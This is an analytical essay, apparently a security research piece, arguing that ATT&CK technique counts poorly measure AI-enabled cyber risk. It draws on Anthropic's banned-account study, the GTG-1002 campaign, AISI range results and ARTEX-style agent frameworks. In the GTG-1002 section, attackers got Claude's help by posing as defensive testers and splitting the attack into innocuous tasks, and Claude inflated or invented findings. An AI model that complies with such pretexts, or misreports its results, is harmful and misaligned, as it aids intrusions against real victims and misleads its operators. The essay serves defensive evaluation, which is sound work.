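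MITRE's phrase "AI-assisted" usefully records that AI took part, but it would fit both an attacker who twice asked a chatbot to fix a broken script and one who handed over most of the work. Investigators also describe the models' role differently. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied related break-ins from April and June 2026 and says the attackers used several models to troubleshoot problems, which sounds like a smaller role than Gambit's figures suggest.

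The techniques listed for a campaign can't show whether its attack method is new, because a command gets the same label whether a model or a person wrote it. The 75% figure, the size of the group and the time saved can go only in the written description on the campaign's page.

MITRE's entry for an earlier case gives an idea of how much detail ATT&CK keeps. The entry, in version 19, covers the spying campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025. It lists the stages of the attack, puts the number of targets at about 30, and says that AI agents carried out the operations with "minimal human involvement". It leaves out Anthropic's estimate of AI's share of the hands-on work and gives no figure for speed. A reader would learn from the description that the campaign was unusual, but counting its techniques would not show this, because scouting, stolen passwords and stolen data appear in a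 great many other intrusions.

### Would more entries solve the problem?

The argument for adding entries is that defenders need names for the attacks they face. Once indirect prompt injection has a number, a company hit by this attack can report it in terms others will recognise, and a security team can check whether it has any defence against it. An entry for operations run by AI agents would let investigators count those operations, which they cannot do with the current technique labels.

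Defenders may be unable to stop a behaviour even after it has been named. MITRE concedes in its entry for Query Public AI Services that preventive controls cannot easily deal with the technique and that much of it happens where the target can't see it. Defenders are still better off knowing that attackers use it.

The objection is that even the fastest update comes after somebody has thought of the method. A tester who adds T1698 to a suite today is testing for a method that researchers had published by 2023. The addition raises the suite's coverage but doesn't help it test for methods that are still unknown.

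More entries are therefore useful for defence, but they mostly bring the record up to date rather than help predict new methods. A catalogue with a label for every flaw and procedure would also lose the middle level of detail that makes ATT&CK usable.

An evaluator can recover much of the missing information without waiting for MITRE. Next to each label, they can note when the flaw became public, how the attacker carried out the step, which earlier steps it depended on, how long it took and how much of the work a person did.

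## Comparing technique counts with the risk posed by real attackers

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) compares the number of ATT&CK techniques used by each of several hundred banned accounts with a score for the risk each account posed. The three researchers work at Anthropic, which can see what people ask its Claude models to do and bans accounts it catches using them for cyberattacks. Technique counts and risk scores were only weakly related, which suggests that the number of techniques an attacker uses is not a good guide to how dangerous they are.

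### The banned accounts

The study covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyber activity. Anthropic found them through automated safeguards and investigations by its threat intelligence team. It banned more accounts than these, but Guru and colleagues kept only those with enough detail to match the user's activity to ATT&CK.

Guru and colleagues identified the techniques described in a summary of each account's activity and labelled them using ATT&CK version 18, the current version at the time. This gave 13,873 observations, which covered all 14 tactics in that version and 482 different entries. They call these entries "techniques" in one place and "sub-techniques" in another, but there are too many to be techniques alone. About 1% of the observations came from ATT&CK's section on mobile devices.

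Together, the accounts covered 482 techniques, equal to about 59% of the 821 techniques and sub-techniques in version 19 of the catalogue, which MITRE released shortly after the study period. That version has 697 for enterprise systems and 124 for mobile devices. The median account covered 16 techniques, or about 2% of the total.

Most of the 832 users wanted help with preparation; 560 used Claude to develop malware, and nearly two thirds used it to disguise files or code. Far fewer used it for the later parts of an attack. Moving through a network, gaining higher privileges, stealing data and doing damage together made up 8.7% of the observations.

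### How Anthropic scored risk

Guru and colleagues call their measure the AI Risk Enablement Score, or ARiES. It runs from 0 to 100 and has three parts:

- **Threat (up to 35 points):** how clear the user's malicious intent was, how skilled they seemed, what threat intelligence suggested about them and how they tried to avoid detection. Claude graded the skill from the user's prompts and tools.
- **Vulnerability (up to 35 points):** how much the model could contribute to the harm, and how the user reached it. Claude Code and the programming interface earn the most points because they make it easier to automate an attack.
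- **Impact (up to 30 points):** the actual or potential consequences, according to Anthropic's safety classifiers and investigators.

Traditional risk formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, on the reasoning that an attack will fail if any of them is missing, so a zero in one makes the whole score zero. Guru and colleagues wanted to know which accounts most deserved defenders' attention, and they describe two cases that multiplication would hide. A beginner who means no harm might experiment with a coding agent and accidentally produce an exploit that spreads from machine to machine. A criminal might have built working malware that has no known victims yet.

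These invented scores show the difference:

| Account | Threat | Vulnerability | Impact | Parts added | Parts multiplied, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner with an accidental exploit | 0 | 30 | 25 | 55 | 0% |
| Criminal with unused malware | 30 | 30 | 0 | 60 | 0% |
| Attacker who is middling on everything | 20 | 20 | 18 | 58 | 20% |

Adding the parts keeps the first two accounts from being overlooked, but also gives three very different situations almost the same score. A high score means that a case is concerning, but Guru and colleagues acknowledge that their scores "are not predictions of whether an attack will be successful".

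### How weak the relationship is

The correlation between the number of techniques an account used and its risk score was r = 0.27, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line prediction from the other can explain:

0.27² = 0.0729, or about 7%

The remaining 93% comes from other differences between the accounts and from errors in the two measurements.

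The 7% figure means that technique counts are very little help in predicting scores. Predicting each account's score from its technique count would give errors only about 4% smaller than guessing the average score every time. If both quantities roughly follow a bell curve, an investigator who picked two accounts at random and guessed that the one with more techniques had the higher score would be right about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

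Accounts with more techniques tend to be somewhat riskier, and this relationship is unlikely to be due to chance. Across the 832 accounts, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.21 to 0.33.

Poor measurement could be hiding a stronger relationship, because random errors usually weaken a correlation. Suppose that 70% of the variation in each measure reflects real differences between accounts and the rest is error. The correlation without those errors would then be

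0.27 ÷ √(0.7 × 0.7) = 0.39

and technique counts would explain about 15% of the variation in risk. That is twice as much as before, but it still leaves most of the variation unexplained.

Changes during the year also suggest that risk can rise without attackers using more techniques. Guru and colleagues rated 33% of accounts as medium risk or higher in the first six months and 56% in the second, while the median number of techniques stayed at 16. They say better detection may have contributed to the rise. In Verizon's annual study of data breaches, the *2026 DBIR* (2026), an analysis of 793 accounts from 11 months of the same data rated fewer than 1% as high or critical risk.

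Other traditional warning signs were no better than breadth at indicating risk. Guru and colleagues found a correlation of 0.28 between technical skill and the score without its points for skill. Skilled attackers also did not use many more techniques. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports an average of about 16 for the least skilled and about 20 for the most skilled.

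### The campaign that scored 100

One attacker, a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002, received the maximum score of 100. Anthropic detected the group's spying campaign in September 2025 and disclosed it that November. The group used 30 techniques, nearly twice the median, across 13 of the 14 tactics. But dozens of medium-risk accounts had comparable profiles, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30 techniques.

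According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group's operators chose the targets and built a framework that ran Claude Code with little supervision. The framework gave separate copies of Claude small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, that each looked legitimate on their own. The operators also claimed to work for real security companies and told Claude it was helping with defensive tests. The framework tracked the whole attack and used the results of these jobs to determine the next ones.

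Anthropic estimated from the volume and timing of the activity that Claude did 80–90% of the hands-on work. People mainly approved important steps, such as moving from scouting to breaking in, using stolen passwords to go further into a network, and choosing which data to take. Anthropic estimated that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign.

The full report gives two examples of how the work was divided:

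| Job | Claude's time | Human operator's time |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a flaw | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes |
| Extracting and sorting a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes |

At the busiest point, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic first announced the rate as thousands per second and corrected it the next day.

Claude also frequently overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. For example, it reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. The attackers had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks at the time. Anthropic confirmed successful break-ins at only a handful of the roughly 30 targets. The maximum score therefore reflects how worrying the operation was more than how successful it was.

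The group relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source programs for scanning networks, cracking passwords and attacking databases. Its own code connected these programs to Claude through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets AI models use other software. So the campaign was new mainly in its speed, its scale and how little people had to do.

Some experts questioned how autonomous the operation was, according to Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reports that the AI researcher Yann LeCun accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" to get open-source models regulated out of existence. Anthropic has a commercial interest in how people see its models, and the 80–90% figure is its own estimate. The technique count can't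 settle the dispute, because it would be 30 whether the AI or humans did the work.

Even the figure of 30 depends on who labels the techniques. MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, the ATT&CK entry for the same operation, lists 26 techniques and sub-techniques. It leaves out three that Guru and colleagues picked out as signs of hands-on work inside a network: logging in to other machines remotely, exploiting remote services and archiving stolen data. The first two belong to the tactic Lateral Movement, which means spreading from one machine to others inside a network. MITRE lists no technique under that tactic, although its description of the campaign mentions lateral movement.

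### Which techniques attackers used

That omission matters because lateral movement was by far the best single predictor of a high-risk account, according to Guru and colleagues. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all 832 accounts.

Several other kinds of hands-on work were three to five times as common among the highest-risk accounts as in the whole group. These included extracting stored passwords from a computer and planting a web shell, a hidden program that lets an attacker control a web server. Phishing and other everyday methods were about as common among the highest-risk accounts as among the lowest-risk ones.

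This finding supports the use of ATT&CK labels. Suppose one attacker uses AI for 16 techniques to write malware, disguise it and send it out, while another uses AI for 16 techniques to steal passwords and move through a company's network. The counts are the same, but the labels show that the second attacker is using AI inside a victim's systems. Someone assessing an AI model could likewise learn more from a list of the techniques it has performed than from a percentage that gives them all equal weight.

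The labels are a limited warning sign, though. Only 6.5% of accounts used Claude for lateral movement, so that label doesn't help rank the other 778 by risk. The evidence on remote services, one of the techniques that Guru and colleagues associate with the highest risk, also comes from fewer than 12 accounts.

The scoring method may also explain part of the link. Guru and colleagues describe lateral movement, password extraction and web shells as carrying "the highest per-actor risk weight in our scoring". If this means that accounts earned extra points for using these techniques, their higher scores are to be expected. Even without extra points, someone already inside a network is likely to score high on impact.

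Guru and colleagues expect these signs to become less useful. Between the first and second halves of the year, use of Claude to find accounts inside a compromised system rose by 8.9%, while phishing fell by 8.6%. More low- and mid-skilled attackers were asking for help with live operations. Once most attackers do this, lateral movement will no longer distinguish the dangerous ones. Guru and colleagues think the main difference will then be the scaffolding that attackers build around the model.

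### How far the results apply

Every observation in the study by Guru and colleagues fitted an ATT&CK category, but this is weak evidence that ATT&CK already describes everything attackers do with AI. The researchers were less likely to include accounts whose activity was hard to match to ATT&CK, and a new method could have received the nearest existing label.

In its own analysis of the data, Verizon checked whether attackers were using AI for unusual techniques by counting the known malicious programs and hacking tools that already use each technique. The median was 55, and fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with one known example or none. This suggests that attackers mostly wanted help with familiar methods. But Verizon also warns that "rare" here means uncommon within ATT&CK, and that the analysis could not identify wholly new techniques.

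Looking only at banned accounts could also make the correlation between breadth and risk too low. If accounts tend to attract attention either by trying many techniques or by doing one very alarming thing, accounts that are both narrow and harmless will be missing from the data. Including them would strengthen the correlation, because they combine low breadth with low risk. Very few accounts were rated high or critical, so r = 0.27 mostly reflects the difference between low-risk and medium-risk accounts. The correlation could be quite different among the most dangerous attackers.

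Anthropic also supplied the data, designed the score and did the scoring, partly with its own model. When Guru and colleagues removed technical skill from the score, the top six accounts stayed in the same order and the ranking of all 832 barely changed (Spearman's correlation was 0.96, where 1 means an identical order). This check addresses one way Claude's grading could have distorted the result, but it does not test the investigators' judgement of impact. A stronger check would be for outside investigators to score the same accounts without knowing how many techniques each had used.

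The company could see only what people did with Claude. An attacker who asked Claude to write malware might have moved through the victim's network by hand or with another company's model. The median of 16 techniques therefore counts only those that users asked for help with, and their full operations may have involved many more.

Guru and colleagues compared attackers rather than AI models, which is the largest limitation for someone who has a model's coverage score. If all 832 users had the same model, and it could perform every technique in ATT&CK, their technique counts would still differ, because some wanted to write malware and others wanted to steal data. The correlation across those users wouldn't show whether models with higher coverage are more dangerous. The correlation across models could be well above 0.27 or below it, and measuring it would require testing many models on both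 known techniques and new problems.

These objections apply less to GTG-1002, because a single example is enough to show that a very worrying operation can have an ordinary technique count. It doesn't show how often this happens. A model's coverage score might still have been a useful warning, since a model had to be competent at many ordinary techniques before anyone could build such a framework around it.

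### Anthropic's proposal for new categories

Guru and colleagues conclude that ATT&CK needs categories that cut across the existing techniques. They want these to cover the "agentic, autonomous, and decision-making behaviors" that link techniques together. Their examples include:

- an AI agent coordinating an attack from beginning to end
- an agent choosing targets by itself
- an agent deciding during an attack what to do next
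- an agent carrying out its decisions without human involvement.

Anthropic said in June 2026 that it was discussing possible changes to ATT&CK with MITRE and developing ways to detect these behaviours without relying on ATT&CK labels. The AI-related entries that MITRE added in October do not fill this gap.

New categories would let investigators count campaigns like GTG-1002's as well as describe them. Shared definitions would also help them compare cases from different AI companies, each of which sees only its own users.

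Writing that definition would be difficult. GTG-1002's operators approved several important steps, so a category for attacks "without human involvement" might exclude the campaign that inspired it. A looser category for attacks with some autonomy could include any attack in which someone let a coding agent run a few commands. Investigators would need to agree on what counts as a human decision and how many an attack could include and still qualify.

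They would also need evidence that most of them lack. Anthropic could read the prompts and see when Claude was waiting for approval. A company that GTG-1002 attacked would have had only the traces on its own systems. Several requests per second would suggest automation, but ordinary scanning programs are fast too. The logs also would not show whether a person had approved the next step. Two investigators could therefore label the same attack differently if only one had access to the AI company's records.

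A yes-or-no label would also become less useful as more attackers adopted the same approach. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), by September 2026 GTG-1002's way of working had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated. If nearly every serious case gets the label, it will no longer help investigators tell those cases apart. Similarly, a coverage score can't distinguish models once they all reach the maximum.

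Numbers describing an attack would stay useful longer than a label, because they would still distinguish an attack with five human decisions from one with fifty after autonomous attacks became common. For GTG-1002, an investigator with access to the prompts might record four to six human decisions per campaign, up to six hours of work by Claude on one job, and about 30 targets in all.

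## Measuring chaining, speed and scale

A model could perform every technique in ATT&CK, one at a time, and still fail to carry out an attack. When testers check a single technique, they usually put the model on the right machine and give it whatever it needs to begin. In a real attack, the model has to reach that point by itself, and each step depends on what the earlier ones produced. If it loses track of a stolen password at step 9, it may be unable to attempt step 10, even if it could perform that step in isolation.

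A model can also be dangerous using only techniques that ATT&CK lists. An attacker who breaks into fifty companies a month is a much bigger problem than one who uses the same techniques to break into one, but both have the same ATT&CK coverage.

### How small failures add up

Suppose an attack has 32 steps and a failure at any of them ends the attempt. If the model completes each step with probability *p*, and the result of one step has no effect on the others, its chance of finishing the attack is

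*p*³²

A model that is 95% reliable at each step completes all 32 steps about 19% of the time (0.95³² = 0.19). At 99% reliability, it completes them about 72% of the time. It needs to be 97.9% reliable at each step to have an even chance of finishing. A coverage score would rarely distinguish between these models, because all of them would almost certainly get credit for every technique.

In practice a failed step often costs the attacker only a little time. The next table shows what happens if the model may try each step once more, assuming that the second try is as likely to work as the first:

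| Reliability of each try | Chance of finishing 32 steps, no retries | Chance with one retry per step |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 72% |
| 95% | 19% | 92% |
| 99% | 72% | 99.7% |

Unlimited retries make an even bigger difference. A model that succeeds on 20% of tries at each step has practically no chance of completing 32 steps without a mistake. If it can retry failed steps without consequence, it will eventually finish, after about 160 tries on average. Whether such a model is harmless or merely slow depends on the consequences of failure, and a defended network can respond to failures by locking an account or alerting someone.

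Retries don't help when a model fails for the same reason every time. Suppose a model always completes 31 of 32 steps but always fails the other. Its average reliability is 96.9%, so the formula gives it a 36% chance of finishing, but it will never finish unless it finds a way around the missing step. Alternative routes can therefore matter more than retries. If two independent routes each work 19% of the time, there is a 35% chance that at least one works.

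Failures may also cluster in particular runs. Suppose a model misunderstands the network at the start of 5% of its runs and gets every later step wrong, but makes no mistakes in the other runs. It is then 95% reliable at each step and finishes 95% of the time. If its failures instead fall in different runs at different steps, every run of an attack with 20 or more steps could contain one, and the model would never finish. For attacks of that length, 95% reliability per step is compatible with any overall success rate from 0% to 95%, so measuring how often a model completes long attacks requires testing it on long attacks.

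### The Last Ones

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI models, built a cyber range called The Last Ones for this purpose. AISI says it simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, from scouting to full control of the network, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the steps fall into nine milestones, so testers can see how far an unfinished run got.

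Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, in April 2026. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

These figures don't fit the simple formula very well. Finishing 3 runs in 10 implies 96.3% reliability per step, and a model that was equally reliable at every step would average about 12 steps in its unfinished runs. Mythos Preview's seven unfinished runs averaged about 18. Some of the later steps may have been much harder for it than the earlier ones, but ten attempts are too few to be sure.

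Later results came quickly:

| Model | Completed attempts at The Last Ones |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5, first result | 2 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5, later result | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |

GPT-5.5's first result comes from Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), and the last two rows come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* By the formula, a model goes from 3 successes in 10 to 6 in 10 when its reliability per step rises from 96.3% to 98.4%, a change that a test of separate techniques could easily miss. With so few attempts, the difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview could be luck. But the newer version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had completed that range before.

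Cooling Tower simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview failed there because it got stuck among the office computers, so AISI could not conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial systems. A long test can miss a skill if the model never reaches the step that needs it. Tests of single techniques are still useful for finding out what a model could do if someone else got it to that step.

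The results also depend on how many tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, each run can use. AISI set a limit of 100 million, and Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached it. More tokens allow more retries, so the model would probably have done better than three successes in ten with a higher limit. The range also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the model might have done worse on a defended network.

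### Do isolated tasks predict whole attacks?

*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) combines several existing tests with new ones to measure whether models that know about security can also attack and defend systems. The collection has more than 10,000 items, including quizzes, capture-the-flag challenges and cyber ranges. Leading models scored about 70% on the knowledge tests but succeeded only 20–40% of the time in attack-and-defence contests, where each agent has to break into an opponent's systems while repairing its own and keeping them running. The success rate on challenges involving robots was 22%.

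*Autonomous Adversary* (Mamun, Gaber and colleagues, 2026) cites CAIBench as evidence that performance on isolated tasks is not a reliable guide to success in a whole operation. The scores support a slightly weaker conclusion, that 70% on a quiz doesn't mean a 70% chance of success in a contest. Although average scores are lower in contests, quiz scores could still predict which models do best in them. If every model scored half as much in contests as on quizzes, the ranking would be the same in both. The contests also involve defence, so a capable attacker could still do badly in them.

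CAIBench gives another reason to doubt predictions based on the model alone. The choice of scaffolding, and how well it suited the model, changed results in the contests by a factor of up to 2.6. A tester who knew only which techniques a model could perform would miss this effect, which could more than double the model's success rate.

AISI's results are more direct evidence, because they compare practical tasks with whole attacks. Six of its shorter, self-contained tasks would each take an expert more than eight hours. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. GPT-5.5 did the same with five and always completed the sixth once AISI removed the limit. Yet with a token limit 40 times as large, GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in only 3 of 10 attempts and the newer Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. Six tasks are a small sample, and a 20-hour attack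 is harder than an eight-hour task partly because it is longer. Still, anyone who had seen only the near-perfect task scores would have expected both models to finish the range far more often.

Mamun and colleagues studied where AI agents fail when chaining attack steps. They gave the agents a nine-step and a ten-step attack to carry out inside a Windows network, and had a second copy of the model check whether each step had worked. The agents either worked alone, wrote themselves a plan first or followed a plan written by an expert. They completed more steps with the expert's plan, which suggests that part of the difficulty was deciding what to do next.

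The agents often failed even with a good plan. They issued badly formed commands, mishandled passwords and lost track of what they had already done. The unstable test network caused some of the failures, so not all of them reflect weaknesses in the models. But keeping track of passwords and past actions matters most when moving from one step to the next, and tests of single techniques don't measure that.

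### ARTEX and similar frameworks

By the summer of 2026, attackers could download software that did much of the chaining for them. In July, a developer released ARTEX, an open-source framework for authorised penetration testing, on GitHub. The operator types a goal in ordinary language, and AI agents turn it into commands and run them. ARTEX has no model of its own and connects to one from another company.

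The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) reports that criminals and state-backed groups had adopted ARTEX by August. They mostly used cheap models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which did not visibly refuse requests described as penetration testing. The developer withdrew ARTEX on 8 October after reports of abuse, but other people had already copied it. By early November researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet.

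Google had seen attackers moving in this direction before ARTEX existed. In September it reported on a criminal who, in the second quarter of 2026, had broken into an organisation's cloud systems and used AI agents to steal passwords on a large scale. The whole campaign, including planning and building, took less than six hours. According to CyberInsider, the attacker combined a coding chatbot, a prompt and prepared instructions for the agents. SecurityBrief Asia reports that attackers were testing frameworks that could manage scanning, handle errors and collect passwords with far less human involvement.

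Scanning for weak systems and stealing passwords are among attackers' most familiar activities. The agents contributed by connecting these tasks and keeping them going when something went wrong. Google reported in November that state-backed and criminal groups were using such frameworks to speed up multi-stage attacks, according to Arghire's *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (2026). Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) likewise describes frameworks that automate and link scouting, testing for flaws and actions after a break-in.

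The FBI matched the ARTEX activity it had seen to existing ATT&CK techniques, including Active Scanning, Valid Accounts and Exploit Public-Facing Application. Existing techniques covered scouting, breaking in, gaining higher privileges and trying to move between machines. But the FBI issued the alert because of how quickly ARTEX linked these techniques and how many targets a small group could attack at once. Some intrusions went from choosing a target to privileged (administrator-level) access in under three hours.

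In a case that Microsoft investigated, an attacker used a similar framework, CyberStrikeAI, against an internet provider. Decipher's *The Age of AI Framework Intrusions is Here* (2026) reports that the operation was searching customer records within 7 minutes of the first command that investigators recovered, and had planted web shells on three more servers by 13 minutes. It carried out several jobs in parallel. When the servers could not connect directly to the outside, it set up another route within minutes, and when a probe failed, it changed the settings and tried again. Such retries and alternative paths make a long chain much more likely to succeed than the simple formula suggests.

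The largest ARTEX campaign described in detail came from a Chinese group that CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) reports that the group used DeepSeek and a second commercial model against several high-value targets. According to the summary of the findings in Trent's *ARTEX at Scale* (2026), one human operator directed parallel attacks on more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days. The agents shared information, changed course when something blocked them and avoided computers with security software. In one intrusion they read about 1.4 billion tokens for planning alone, 14 times AISI's limit for a complete run of The Last Ones.

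The campaign ran more than 1,500 commands an hour, about 37 times the speed of a person, according to Bangkokbiznews' *CrowdStrike อ้างแฮกเกอร์จีน ใช้ AI ‘โจมตี 200 องค์กรทั่วโลก’* (2026). That rate measures only activity, and an agent can run many useless commands. CrowdStrike confirmed at least nine break-ins, according to Red Code's *Chinese hackers use ARTEX AI in automated attacks against 200 orgs* (2026). That is roughly one for every 22 targets. The victims included foreign ministries in two Latin American countries, so the campaign did serious damage even with a low success rate. The account comes from CrowdStrike alone, and Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) notes that no government or victim had publicly confirmed it.

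### Familiar techniques, greater harm

In its post of 24 November, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, the NCSC found that attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses and said that the agents' tools "provide no new capability the typical threat actor would have access to". But compared with people working without them, the frameworks were faster, cheaper to run at scale and more thorough in their searches, and they learned from failures immediately. Martin reports that the agency also described the frameworks as contributing to "an uplift in capability".

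Those two statements can both be true. Any competent attacker could already get a scanner or a password cracker, but far fewer had the time and skill to run dozens of such tools in the right order against hundreds of organisations. The frameworks gave attackers that ability, and the FBI says people with minimal expertise can now run complex operations against several targets at once.

The NCSC's findings are a good argument for using ATT&CK to decide what to defend against today. Attackers with the latest frameworks still use the techniques it describes, and the NCSC thinks good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen. For example, removing an old password from a public web page protects a company from anyone who might have used it, however quickly a person or an AI agent would have found it.

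The same findings count against using technique coverage to measure harm. If attackers use the same techniques in November as they did in August, coverage stays the same, even if they reach many more victims. A count of techniques would not have reflected the change that made the NCSC and the FBI issue their warnings. In its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects this pattern to continue, with AI unlikely to change what attackers want but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient and let them operate at greater scale.

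Speed also makes alarms less useful, because somebody has to respond before the attacker finishes, whereas fixing a flaw works however fast the attack is. The frameworks are noisy and set off many alarms, but the FBI warns that defenders may still have too little time to act on them. The NCSC expects that future frameworks could be quieter.

### Four measures that a count leaves out

A technique count could stay the same despite changes in how long an attack takes, how much each success costs, how many targets are under attack at once or how much humans help.

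**Time to objective** is the time from the start of an attack until the attacker first reaches the goal. It means little unless the tester says what counts as the start and the goal. The published figures for real attacks cover very different stretches:

| Attack | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some ARTEX intrusions (FBI) | Choosing a target | Administrator-level control | Under 3 hours |
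| CyberStrikeAI at an internet provider (Decipher) | First command recovered | First searches of customer records | 7 minutes |
| Password theft reported by Google | Break-in to a cloud system | Campaign under way | Under 6 hours |

The 7-minute attack may not have been 25 times as fast as the ARTEX attacks, because Microsoft's figure leaves out any preparation before the first recovered command. It is also unclear when the six hours in Google's case began. ITPro's *‘We can assume that all threat actors are using AI’* counts the break-in as part of the six hours, while CyberInsider applies the figure to building and launching the campaign. In a controlled test, the evaluator can set the start and end points, and should also report the runs that never reached the goal. Otherwise a model that succeeds once, in 5 minutes, and fails 99 times will look faster than one that always succeeds in 10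 minutes.

**Cost per success** is the total cost of all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of successes. On The Last Ones, ten runs at the full limit would use a billion tokens, which is at most 333 million tokens per success with three successes and 167 million with six. This measure can reverse a ranking based on success rates. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that the security company XBOW found Mythos Preview more precise than other models at finding flaws, but that giving a cheaper GPT-5.5 agent more time often produced equal or better results for less money. An attacker with a fixed budget might therefore prefer the less capable model.

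Costs are already low enough to matter. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run on AISI's harder Zero Energy range took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing.

**Simultaneous targets** is the number of organisations under attack at the same moment. This can be lower than the campaign total, since an attacker who reaches 200 organisations in 11 days might work on all of them at once or on a few at a time. An evaluator should also count attempted and breached targets separately. Vapor Panda attempted more than 200 and breached at least nine. Most ranges contain a single company, so they can't be used to measure how well a framework handles fifty at once.

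**Human interventions per operation** is the number of times a person makes a decision, corrects an error or gives a new instruction after the attack has begun. Anthropic's estimate for GTG-1002 covered only critical decisions. Leaving out other interventions can make an attack look more autonomous than it was, so the evaluator needs to say whether routine approvals and checks count too. Frequent interventions limit scale, because a person who has to step in every few minutes can't supervise many attacks at once.

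### Two attackers with the same coverage

Suppose two attackers each use the same 40 of the 227 enterprise techniques, which gives both a coverage of 17.6%. The first is a skilled team that attacks one company at a time and uses a chatbot for advice. The second is a single operator with an agent framework. These figures are invented:

| Measure | Skilled team | Operator with agents |
|---|---|---|
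| Techniques used | 40 | 40 |
| Time per attempt | 5 days | 1 day |
| Simultaneous targets | 1 | 50 |
| Success rate | 50% | 5% |
| Cost per attempt | $5,000 | $100 |
| Human interventions per attempt | 200 | 1 |

In 30 days, the team makes 6 attempts and breaks into 3 companies. The operator makes 1,500 attempts and breaks into 75. Each success costs the team $10,000 and the operator $2,000. The human workloads are similar, at 40 interventions a day for the team and 50 for the operator, but the operator breaks into 25 times as many companies.

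A test that measured only the success rate would score the team ten times higher than the operator. That ranking could suit a company with one valuable secret, which cares most about the chance that a determined attacker gets in. For a national agency responsible for thousands of small organisations, the operator is probably the greater threat. The agency would also need to know what the attackers did once inside, because three break-ins at power stations could do more harm than 75 at small shops.

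The two attackers also require different defences. A company that takes two days to investigate an alarm may stop the team halfway through, but the operator will have finished a day earlier. The operator, however, depends on the 5% of companies with an easy way in. If half of those companies fixed their weaknesses, the operator's success rate would fall to 2.5% and the cost of each break-in would double to $4,000, even though both attackers would still use the same 40 techniques.

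## Testing adaptation to unfamiliar defences

A technique label shows what a model did, but not which defences it had to overcome. A model that logs in with a stolen password gets the label Valid Accounts, even if the password was all it needed. It gets the same label if the login page also asks for a code from the employee's phone and the model finds a way around this, for example by using an older account without that protection.

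To judge how a model would cope with unfamiliar defences, an evaluator also needs to know which defence the model faced, whether that defence stopped the technique and what the model did next.

Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*, from a company that tests AI models for their developers, describes a way to record how much harder the defences make each step. Before any model takes a test, Irregular rates each step for several skills. One of these is operational security, which includes understanding defences and adapting to them in real time. If a step has *n* ratings, *c*₁ to *c*ₙ, its difficulty is

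ln(e^*c*₁ + … + e^*c*ₙ − (*n* − 1))

A step's score is therefore the rating of its hardest part. A technique whose technical work rates 3.0 scores 3.0 if there are no defences, but 6.0 if getting past the defences rates 6.0.

Irregular used this approach to rate MITRE's re-creation of attacks by APT29, a hacking group linked to Russian intelligence. Staying hidden added almost nothing to the difficulty of moving to a second computer but accounted for most of the difficulty of collecting data there. The technique labels would not have shown this difference. Still, the ratings describe the test, so evaluators have to run a model against a defence to learn how it responds.

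### Blocking the expected route

A tester could do this in four stages:

1. Run the model many times on an unchanged network, recording how often it reaches the goal, how long it takes and which route it uses.
2. Block the usual route or change the network so that the route no longer works. A defence that the testers wrote themselves is best, because the model cannot have read about it.
3. Check that a human expert can still reach the goal another way.
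4. Run the model again without mentioning the change. Record whether it recovers after hitting the block, how much time it loses compared with the first runs and how many alarms it sets off.

The main result is the recovery rate:

recovery rate = blocked runs that went on to succeed ÷ all blocked runs

This fraction should exclude runs that failed before reaching the block and runs that happened to take another route. The tester should count both separately, because a model that notices a defence and avoids it may be more capable than one that hits it and recovers. The expert's check matters because if the block leaves no way through, every model will have a recovery rate of zero, however adaptable it is.

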